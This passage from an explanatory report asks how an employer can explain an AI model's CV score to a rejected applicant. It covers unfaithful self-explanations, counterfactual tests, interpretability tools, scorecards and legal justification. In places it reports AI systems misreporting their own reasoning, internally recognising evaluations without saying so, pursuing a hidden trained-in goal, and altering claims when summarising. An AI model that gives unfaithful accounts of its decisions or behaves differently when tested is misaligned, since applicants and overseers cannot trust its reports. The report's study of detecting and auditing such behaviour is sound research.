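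OpenAI makes a similar distinction on its alignment blog. It aims for reasoning that lets a monitor notice misbehaviour, but considers full faithfulness too strict a requirement and "operationally hard or impossible to measure". An employer's duty is closer to requiring full faithfulness, because the employer has to explain ordinary decisions as well as suspicious ones.

Better models may narrow the gap. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mentioned cues significantly more often than other models. In Young's study, the newer DeepSeek model also did better than the older one, but model size barely predicted the results. However, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's own evaluations found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier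 models. An employer cannot assume that an upgrade will make the stated reasons more reliable.

### Asking what would have changed the score

The builder could instead ask the model for a counterfactual, such as the smallest change to the CV that would have raised the score to 70. Unlike a list of reasons, the reply is easy to check with a counterfactual test.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to explain their own predictions in three simple tasks. In one, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers could run all of them and find the smallest change that would actually have reversed each prediction.

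When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, 97% of the models' suggestions worked on the income task. Most suggestions changed far more than necessary. For house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house the data allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When they asked for the smallest change, the suggestions became modest and only 36% worked. On average across all tasks, the models found the smallest effective change 15% of the time.

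An applicant could therefore get a true but useless answer, such as that a doctorate and ten more years of experience would have earned an interview, or a more useful one that is probably false, such as that one more year would have been enough. Random variation does not explain the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of the suggestions that had originally failed did so under every wording. More capable models did no better, although the newest in the study dates from 2025. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals.

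Checking the model's suggestions solves much of the problem. In *Mind the Gap: From Plausible to Valid Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl and colleagues (2025) had models generate several varied counterfactuals and kept those that changed the prediction. This was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. For the CV, the builder could collect ten suggestions and test each one like any other edit. The employer could then tell the applicant about a suggestion that worked, because the test supports it regardless of where it came from.

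### Sending the reasons to the applicant

Suppose the model's output gives limited experience as the reason for the 58, and the employer copies that into its letter. In the three-field example, the career gap kept the applicant from getting an interview, and experience made no difference. The applicant might spend a year gaining experience, apply again with the same gap, and be rejected again.

The employer would also have given an inaccurate answer to a legal request, as the credit bureau apparently did in CK's case. The fact that the model wrote the account itself is not evidence that the account is true. A lender subject to Regulation B has the same problem if it lets a model choose the reasons stated in its notice.

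Under the narrow reading of Article 86 of the AI Act, the employer would gain even less from including the model's reasons in the letter, because they are unverified claims that the letter does not need.

If a recruiter read the sentence about limited experience and rejected the applicant because of it, the employer can truthfully give limited experience as the recruiter's reason, however the model arrived at the 58. The employer still cannot give it as the reason for the score. If the recruiter looked only at the score, the employer cannot give limited experience as the reason for the rejection either.

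### When the interface returns only a summary

The main closed-model providers return at most a summary of the model's reasoning, and that reasoning may itself be incomplete. If the summary leaves out the career gap, the builder cannot tell whether the reasoning left it out too. Young's comparison suggests that this matters, because in more than half of the cases only the reasoning showed any trace of the cue. The provider's summariser determines whether a summary would keep that trace, and customers cannot inspect it.

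Results from open-weight models therefore do not carry over. A rate of 89.9% for a model's full reasoning is weak evidence about a summary of a different model's reasoning. The builder also cannot use Jia and Mu's test on encrypted reasoning, because the test requires editing a step and the builder can edit only the reasons that the model writes in its visible output.

The builder can measure how often the text it receives mentions a factor that affects the score. It does not need to plant a cue, because the counterfactual test showed that the gap has a large effect on this CV. It can count how many of the 30 summaries and sets of reasons mention the gap as a reason for the low score. If only three do, the employer knows that this text can omit the most important factor. A count of 27 would be reassuring about career gaps, but not about names or addresses.

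### What the reasons are good for

A self-explanation is best used as a list of things to test. A two-page CV contains dozens of details that might have affected the score, and testing them all takes many queries. The builder can instead ask the model for its reasons ten or twenty times, collect every factor that appears, and remove or change each one in turn. This makes use of Zaman and Srivastava's finding, since a factor that appears in only one explanation out of ten still gets onto the list. The builder also has to add factors that models tend not to mention, such as name, address, age and signs of parenthood, or it will test only the reasons that sound respectable.

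If the reasoning for one applicant includes a remark that she is close to retirement, the employer should investigate at once, even though the remark might not have affected the score. But the absence of any mention of age is very little evidence that age played no part.

The model's reasons can also expose mistakes even when they aren't faithful. If they cite a missing degree, but the degree is on page two of the CV, the product probably dropped that page. Showing applicants the reasons, labelled as unverified output, may also help find such mistakes.

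Finally, a model can turn verified findings into a readable letter. Reporting what somebody else established is easier than explaining itself, but the employer should still compare the draft with the findings. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise documents whose claims conflicted with what the models had learned in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim as written only about two-thirds of the time, and some other models reversed claims with no sign of the change. Many of those documents contained dangerous or prejudiced claims, so a routine rejection letter carries less risk, but a model might still soften a sensitive finding, such as that an applicant's name lowered the score.

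## Whether access to the model's internals would help

For explaining a single decision, the best evidence so far suggests that access to the model's internals adds little to what the builder can learn by editing the applicant's CV and running the model again. The employer might prefer to look inside the model because its stated reasons can leave out the factor that lowered a score. If the base-model provider opened its model, or the builder switched to an open-weight one, the builder could save every number the model calculated while processing the CV. Researchers have tools that make these numbers readable, and the tools have helped to find faults in real models.

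### Four ways of reading a model

The tools all start from activations, the lists of numbers a model produces for each token at each layer. One activation can contain thousands of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning on their own.

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a short list of ingredients. Researchers train it to rebuild each activation h from a large dictionary of directions:

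h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a direction, or "feature", zᵢ is its strength, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. For the part of the CV that describes two years away from work, the tool might return the labels "employment dates", "family care" and "formal English", with a strength for each.

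*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and warns that a feature can be readable or useful without being part of how the model reached its answer. An active "family care" feature would suggest that the model had registered the caring, but the builder would still have to show that this lowered the score. An inactive feature would be weak evidence that the model had missed the caring, because the dictionary may have spread the concept over several other features.

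Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines models in which one direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the activations. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match when the autoencoder was retrained. One autoencoder appeared to explain 99.96% of the variation but missed a third of the variation outside the dominant direction. Handling that direction separately raised the share of top features that matched to between 73% and 99.5%.

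A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations in sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the method is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so a description can't be checked directly.

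*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports using the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The method's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But the descriptions also contained many false details about the text, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and check them by other methods.

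Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself. A description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does, just as "the woman in the blue coat" can pick out the right person even when her coat is green. They worry that regulators will treat these descriptions as testimony, or treat a missing description as proof of innocence. An employer should therefore not quote such a description to an applicant as the reason for a rejection.

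An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used one on a model that others had trained to make users guess the word "tree" without writing it. The oracle revealed both the word and the aim of the game. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and base its answer on that text, which anyone with the text could do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that oracles they had trained could invent confident answers, and that rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. If the builder asked whether the career gap had lowered the score, the question itself might prompt the oracle to give a plausible yes.

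Attribution graphs trace steps inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features that are easier to read, then mapped how these features contributed to particular output tokens. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers checked this path in the original model by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the answer became "Sacramento".

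A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand such a graph, and testing it can take longer. Automation is reducing this work. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe graphs without human help and identify groups of features responsible for harmful advice from Llama 3.1 8B. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling, but tests it on only 15 reference graphs from one model.

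A graph for the applicant would trace the token "58". If the model had written its reasons first, the builder might need more graphs to trace those reasons back to the CV. The prompt would also be much longer than the Dallas prompt.

| Tool | What it returns | Result on a real model | How much it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labelled features and their strengths | Steered the language of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but less well than a simpler method | Varies; a high overall figure can hide large gaps |
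| Natural-language autoencoder | A short description of an activation | Helped trace Claude's Russian replies to faulty training data | 60% to 80% of the variation at one layer |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Revealed a secret word in a specially trained model | No general figure |
| Attribution graph | A map of steps leading to an output token | Showed the step from Dallas to Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried |

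None of these figures measures the share of decisions a tool can explain. A description could capture 80% of the variation in an activation and still miss the part that lowered the score. Lindsey and colleagues caution that even the graphs that gave satisfying insight captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three of these tools on a question close to the applicant's. They reasoned that a good explanation of a model's behaviour should help somebody predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. To test this, they needed many real behaviours and reliable evidence about what changed them, so they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE:

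1. Run a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations.
2. Have an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, run each version 30 times, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

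In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B generated an explanation of a computer program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the actual range is 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only one run.

Further edits narrowed down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. Removing the rest of the program made little difference, and the error rate was still 73% with a comment that explained the calculation. The names had misled the model, presumably because "max" and "min" usually mark the ends of a range.

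The pipeline also found misleading reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only four runs. A builder could test for the same problem by changing the order of the jobs or skills on a CV.

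The investigator and judge cost roughly $1 to $2 per investigation, not counting the cost of running the model under study, which the researchers hosted themselves. For a builder paying the earlier price of 2.4 cents per request, running the original prompt and 5 to 15 edits would add about $4 to $12. The investigator needs only prompts and outputs, so the method also works on a closed model.

Access to the model's internals would not reveal a clear cause for every score. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the pipeline's explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and treat only the measured effects of the edits as reliable. When they selected cases for their main test, they filtered out between one-third and two-thirds of the claims because the causes were vague.

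### Three tools that did not help

In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In some conditions it could use one of three tools up to five times. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same task.

The table shows results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an edit that matters than to one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

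| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's score much worse. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. They still did not help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each one.

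The tools' output tended to mention both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only three. For the applicant, it might return "career gap" and "weak candidate" without indicating whether one led to the other.

Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, and chose a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In other cases the descriptions corrected a wrong prediction, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

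Better autoencoders may not solve this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave their autoencoder information from more layers and earlier tokens, and trained it to make fewer false claims. It improved on most tests, but not at identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, the builder has to run the model on the different prompt to find out.

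### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as training data. They showed a model its own conversation, described an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no when asked whether the edit would change its behaviour. They did this with Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

Both models improved on new cases, including conversations from a different source, and did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the transcript alone. They also improved on planted-cue tests of the kind used to study self-explanations, although they had not been trained on any. Earlier training of this sort had generalised only narrowly, for example from one format of planted cue to another.

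Even so, the larger model recognised only 45% of the cues that had changed its answers to exam questions. The full explanations that the models were trained to write helped weaker models predict what would happen after an edit, but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

The models also seemed to have no special insight into their own behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The improvement seems to come from learning how a model tends to behave, which requires experiments but not introspection.

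A provider could do this training without giving others access to its model's internals. In one trial, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict itself while keeping its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The builder could use the trained model to choose which edits to try, but would still need to run them before writing to the applicant.

### How far the negative result reaches

The tool test used models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, and a recruitment product may use a far larger one. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The test therefore does not cover attribution graphs combined with interventions, such as swapping Texas for California.

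The same kinds of tools had also helped in earlier tests on models that researchers trained to hide something. In the word-guessing game, "tree" stood out because it wasn't in the prompt. A career gap is already in the prompt, so the builder learns nothing new by finding it in the activations.

Anyone who could run the models in this test could also have edited the prompt and observed the result. The tools might be more useful for questions that no edit can answer, and their failure on an easier question is only indirect evidence about those cases. But editing the prompt can usually show whether a career gap lowered a score, so the negative result matters a great deal for the employer's letter.

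### Other uses for internals

Editing the CV only tests factors someone has thought of, and the model's internals may suggest others. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. A screening model might similarly infer an applicant's native language from a CV but be unable to report it reliably. An auditor who saw the language mentioned in descriptions of the model's activations could then test whether it affected scores.

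This advantage may shrink as models improve, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essays alone. Karvonen and colleagues also question how often the tools suggest causes that nobody would have guessed. They described to two older Claude models four odd behaviours that natural-language autoencoders had helped to explain, and asked for likely causes. Each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

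Access to internals could also help a regulator check a provider's claims. A provider might report that its model treats matched CVs equally, but that result would mean less if the model responded differently to artificial tests than to real applications. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked in Claude Opus 4.6's activations for signs that it was treating a prompt as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model's written output never mentioned the possibility. Šekrst and Geld object that the signs might reflect how artificial the prompts looked rather than a belief about being tested. A regulator would want to know about either, because both could make the test unrepresentative.

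In another audit, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Natural-language autoencoders helped the agents find the underlying cause, even without the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Finding no problem would be much less informative. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss an important problem, so a provider could not prove that its model was fair by producing graphs that show nothing unusual.

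Access also lets a builder change the model, as Karvonen and Marks did to reduce differences in interview rates. Such a repair could help applicants more than an explanation would. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which editing a model's internals changed its answer through a route the model did not normally use. A successful repair therefore does not prove what caused the original decision.

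### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model mainly benefits the employer by giving it control over the experiment. The builder can test the applicant's CV on the same model file for years, see the token probabilities and raw reasoning, and repeat the arithmetic exactly, which a closed model may not allow. No provider charges per request or limits the number of tests, although the builder still pays for computing time.

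The hardware can be expensive. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, which fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 processor. A 397-billion-parameter model needs about 794 gigabytes, which is more than eight of these processors can hold. The builder could store the parameters less precisely, but that might change the scores, so it would have to use the same compressed version for decisions and later tests.

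Tools for reading activations cost extra. The main training stage of a natural-language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,700, excluding staff time and failed attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published autoencoders for some open-weight models, but these are slow to use because they generate around 500 tokens for every activation. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

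An employer that set up its own screening system this way could also take on a provider's duties under the AI Act. It may be better for the software company to run the model and for the employer to secure testing rights by contract. The company would have to check that the open-weight model assesses CVs at least as well as the closed one, because applicants would gain little from clearer explanations if the decisions got worse.

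A closed-model provider could offer many of the same benefits without releasing its parameters, by keeping old versions available for testing and returning token probabilities. These measures would currently help the employer explain the 58 more than a complete record of the model's activations would.

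## Letting fixed rules make the decision

The employer has to investigate the score of 58 because a language model produced it. The builder could instead have the model find facts in each CV and have ordinary software apply a published rule to them. Suppose a scorecard for the analyst's job gives 5 points for each year of relevant experience, 30 for a professional certificate and up to 30 for a skills test, and the employer interviews everyone with at least 80 points. An applicant with four years' experience, the certificate and 24 points on the test scores 74, so the employer rejects them.

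The explanation is the sum 4 × 5 + 30 + 24 = 74. The employer can also say what would have changed the decision. One more year of experience would have given 79 points, still one short of the required 80, but two more years would have given 84. Six more points on the test would have given 80. The employer doesn't need to repeat the calculation 30 times, because the same facts always give the same total. SHAP would add nothing, because a year of experience is worth 5 points whatever else the CV contains.

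A language model can still write the letter if it is given the completed calculation. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), models received a ranked list of the factors in a simple credit formula and repeated the ranking correctly in all 1,500 outputs. Arunkumar also recommends basing explanations of eligibility decisions on the decision rule, since a model that explains a refusal in its own words may leave out some of the reasons.

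### When a fact is wrong

Suppose the applicant worked as an analyst from 2018 to 2022 and again from 2024 to 2026, and the model missed the second job.

| Criterion | What the software used | Points | What was true | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant experience | 4 years | 20 | 6 years | 30 |
| Certificate | Yes | 30 | Yes | 30 |
| Skills test | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | | 74 | | 84 |

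The applicant should have had an interview. A letter that gives only "you scored 74 and needed 80" is accurate but hides the mistake. If the letter includes "relevant experience: 4 years", the applicant can see at once what went wrong. The employer could also show applicants the extracted facts and let them correct mistakes before it scores their applications.

Small error rates add up. If a model reads each fact correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a scorecard that takes three facts from each CV will have at least one wrong for about 24 of the 400 applicants. With ten facts, the figure is about 73. Many of those mistakes would not change the result, but some would.

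The builder can prevent some errors by giving the model simpler work. For example, the model can copy out start and end dates, and software can subtract them. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) instruct their model to propose only features that it can find directly in the text, without counting, calculating ratios or making subjective judgements.

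Deciding whether experience is "relevant" still takes judgement. If the model doesn't count two years at a logistics firm, the applicant loses ten points, and the employer will find that as hard to explain as the score of 58. The employer could publish a list of job titles that count, but that would be unfair to people with unusual titles. A criterion such as "overall potential, 0 to 30" would be worse, because it puts the model's unexplained score back into the scorecard.

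### SCHUFA's published scorecard

SCHUFA's new score is a scorecard of this kind. According to SCHUFA, people earn points on each of twelve criteria, and the total ranges from 100 to 999. PwC Legal reports that a person with no payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. SCHUFA also provides a tool that lets people recalculate their score from their own data.

People have still had trouble correcting the facts. In one complaint that vzbv collected, a person disputed SCHUFA's record of how long they had lived at their address. SCHUFA would correct it only if they paid for and supplied an official certificate, and it did not tell them where the information had come from.

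Other people objected to the criteria themselves. One had more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts, but scored only 695. Another asked what their home had to do with their finances, which adding up the points correctly does not explain. Some felt pressure not to switch to cheaper providers, because switching lowered their score. A published rule lets people work out how to improve their score, including in ways that leave them worse off.

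A published score also explains a decision only if the lender used that score. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, summarises German press investigations which found that SCHUFA has offered a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, and that some large customers can buy additional information drawn from 40 criteria. SCHUFA replies that it never promised to offer only one score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) criticises the secrecy but defends using different models, arguing that a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 loan. The switch to the new score is also slow. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25% of companies have moved from its old industry scores, and expects about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026.

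An employer could create the same problem by showing recruiters the model's overall impression of each candidate next to the scorecard total. Applicants could check the total and still not know why they were rejected.

### How much accuracy the rules cost

The best-known argument for this kind of design is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the original model would itself be an understandable model that could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that understandable models are less accurate, at least for data that already come in meaningful columns.

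Credit data come in such columns, yet a simple model can perform considerably worse on them than a complex one. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* compares logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight per factor, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The regression scored 0.27 and XGBoost 0.38 on a measure of how well each identified the borrowers who later defaulted, where higher is better. A more carefully designed understandable model might have closed some of the gap, so this does not refute Rudin, but a lender cannot assume that the simple formula will do as well.

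A CV has no columns, so somebody has to create them. Butler and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write ten yes-or-no questions for each of three tasks and answer them for every case. A logistic regression then made the decision:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + b₁₀f₁₀

In the credit task, p is the probability that an applicant is a bad risk, fⱼ is 1 if the answer to question j is yes and 0 if it is no, and bⱼ is the weight the regression learned from past cases. One question was whether an applicant was using more than 40% of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. Its weight was 0.652, so a "yes" multiplied the odds of being a bad risk by about 1.9 (e^0.652). After each round, Claude saw which cases the formula had got wrong and replaced the least useful questions.

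| Task | Formula using word counts | Formula using ten questions | Claude deciding alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit risk | 62.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |
| Emotion in online comments | 31.3% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Topic of a news story | 80.0% | 81.3% | 89.7% |

In the credit task, Claude on its own did barely better than chance. It called about 81% of applicants bad risks when only half were. But the comparison favours the formula, which had learned from 400 past cases, while Claude had seen no examples. The credit data were also numbers from a table, so ordinary software could have answered the ten questions without any risk of misreading. The news stories are closer to CVs because they are free text, and on those the formula was about eight percentage points less accurate than Claude.

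Most of that loss probably comes from reducing a text to ten answers rather than from using a simple formula. *IDEA* (2026) tested this by giving the same factors, drawn up with a language model's help, to a logistic regression and a small neural network. Average accuracy over three datasets was 66.7% for the regression and 67.4% for the network. A builder who wants better decisions should therefore try to improve the questions before giving up the readable formula.

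Language models can help suggest those questions. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) had language models compare items in pairs and give reasons for their preferences, then used a statistical model to find the features behind those reasons. This worked better than asking GPT-5.4 for the features directly, and the features matched the accuracy of established methods but were fewer and less repetitive. The models' reasons may be unfaithful, but that matters less here than in a letter to an applicant, because they only suggest criteria, which the employer can read, test and reject before any of them affects a decision.

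A builder can also stop using the model once the rule exists. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to design medical checklists in which every item is worth one point, and staff then apply them without a model. An employer could do the same by asking applicants to enter their years of experience and certificates on a form. This would remove the risk of a model misreading an application, though applicants might exaggerate.

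### Named concepts and quoted passages

Some developers build the restriction into the model itself by training a "concept bottleneck" model, which estimates a set of named concepts, such as "has managed a team", and decides from those estimates alone. A builder who can use a closed model only through its interface cannot retrain it this way, so the nearest substitute is to ask it yes-or-no questions. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that such answers lose the detail needed for finer distinctions.

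Estimates on a scale keep more detail than yes-or-no answers but can reflect information that the concept's name does not cover. If a model puts "has managed a team" at 0.9 for a man and 0.7 for a woman with the same work history, gender would affect the decision, but the explanation would mention only management experience. Yes-or-no answers can have the same bias if the model gives "yes" more readily for men. The builder can test for this bias by changing the name on the CV, as before. The test is easier here because the builder can check each concept separately.

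Another safeguard is to make the model quote the passage that supports each fact, and have software check that the quotation appears in the CV. This catches invented facts but not omissions. In the scorecard example, the model could quote "2018–2022" and still overlook the second job. And if the model also makes the decision, a genuine quotation doesn't show that the decision depended on that passage.

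### When a person decides

The employer could instead leave the decision to a recruiter, who reads the CV, considers the model's assessment and writes down the reasons. The employer can use those reasons to answer the applicant's letter if the recruiter really made the decision.

People often follow a model's recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates in up to 90% of cases. Górski mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on opaque risk assessments because the "computer said so".

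Recruiters do not always follow the system's recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured how fairly shortlists treated men and women, with higher scores being fairer. The system's own recommendations scored at most 0.699, the candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, and recruiters searching by hand scored 0.813. The recruiters must have made real choices, because otherwise the first two scores would have been the same. Their picks were still slightly less fair than when they searched by hand, perhaps because they were choosing from the system's list.

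Overruling a recommendation does not always improve the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to job test results tended to hire worse employees. According to the review, this finding does not show that language models assess people well, or that less human discretion is always better.

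Better information may help more than changing how people and software share the decision. In the two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI-run interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from their CVs. This suggests that some of the error in any CV scorecard comes from the CV itself, though the advantage may be particular to early-career technical jobs, where CVs reveal relatively little.

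*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also warns that seeing a score can anchor a reviewer's judgement, and that a product's presentation can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. An employer can reduce this risk by having recruiters record a provisional decision and their reasons before they see the score. If a recruiter then changes the decision, the record shows that the score probably played a part. This takes longer than confirming a list, so the employer loses some of the benefit of buying the product.

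### Justifying the decision instead

Górski thinks technical explanation is the wrong aim when a company answers a consumer. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how the conclusion follows from them, but nobody expects the judge to report which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the case. Judges in Poland often rely on expert witnesses, but cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert reached that conclusion. Górski applies the same standard to banks that buy credit scores.

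Such a justification would tell the applicant the job's requirements, the facts the employer relied on, why those facts matter for the work, and how they led to the rejection. Saying "The model gave you 58" would not be enough, and neither would a list of SHAP values, which Górski considers a tool for developers. Górski cites earlier research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of passages highlighted as important to a model's decision.

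Rudin would replace the opaque model so that people can read the true explanation, while Górski would let the bank keep its model but require the bank to justify the result under the applicable rules. The scorecard satisfies Rudin but only partly satisfies Górski, because the employer still has to explain why a year of experience should be worth 5 points.

The main weakness of Górski's proposal is that somebody can write a good justification for a decision that had another cause. Suppose the model rejected the applicant because of the career gap. The employer could write that the job needs six years' experience and that the model found only four, without mentioning the gap. Górski concedes that language models can produce "seemingly convincing" justifications, and hopes to support them with logical rules written by experts. Those rules would make a justification more consistent but would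 not show that it was the reason for the decision.

People can also adjust their criteria to justify a choice. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Uhlmann and Cohen asked participants to assess a man and a woman for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. Participants tended to treat whichever quality the man had as more important, which gave them a respectable reason for preferring him. When they had to commit to their criteria before learning the candidates' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

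The employer can apply the same remedy by fixing its criteria before applications arrive. It can also test a justification against its other decisions. If it tells the applicant that four years' experience was too little, but 30 of the 90 people it interviewed had four years or less, experience cannot be the whole reason. This test requires only the employer's own records, not access to the model. A justification that passes may still be false, because a consistent pattern may have another cause.

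### Work that does not fit a scorecard

Some qualities are hard to reduce to points. A scorecard can count years of management, but a cover letter may show a kind of good judgement that nobody thought to list. Self-taught applicants may have a skill without the certificate that is supposed to prove it. The news results suggest that a model reading a whole text can use information that ten questions miss.

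That is a good reason not to use a scorecard for everything, but a weaker reason to let a model reject people without one. The employer could use published minimum requirements to decide whom to reject at the first stage, and have recruiters compare everyone else. People rejected at the first stage would get an exact explanation, while those rejected later would get a recruiter's reasons, which are less certain. This division works only if the requirements matter for the job. If an employer demanded six years' experience merely to shorten the list, it could explain those rejections exactly but could not justify them.

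### Are people any easier to explain?

Defenders of language models often reply that it is unfair to expect more of a model than of human decision-makers, who are opaque too. A recruiter cannot list everything that influenced a decision, and employers rejected applicants long before they used software to do so.

The comparison between people and models is right about stated reasons. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants gave reasons that depended on whom they wanted to choose, much as models leave out cues that changed their answers, so a recruiter's sincerity is not enough to establish why an applicant was rejected. The comparison is also a good argument against demanding a full account of a model's internals, since no court demands the equivalent from a person.

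Models are easier to test than people. The builder can remove the career gap from the CV and run the same model 30 times, but a recruiter who has read a CV cannot forget it and read a different version. While the model remains available, the employer can therefore collect better evidence about the model's decision than about a recruiter's, and so has less excuse for passing on reasons it has not checked.

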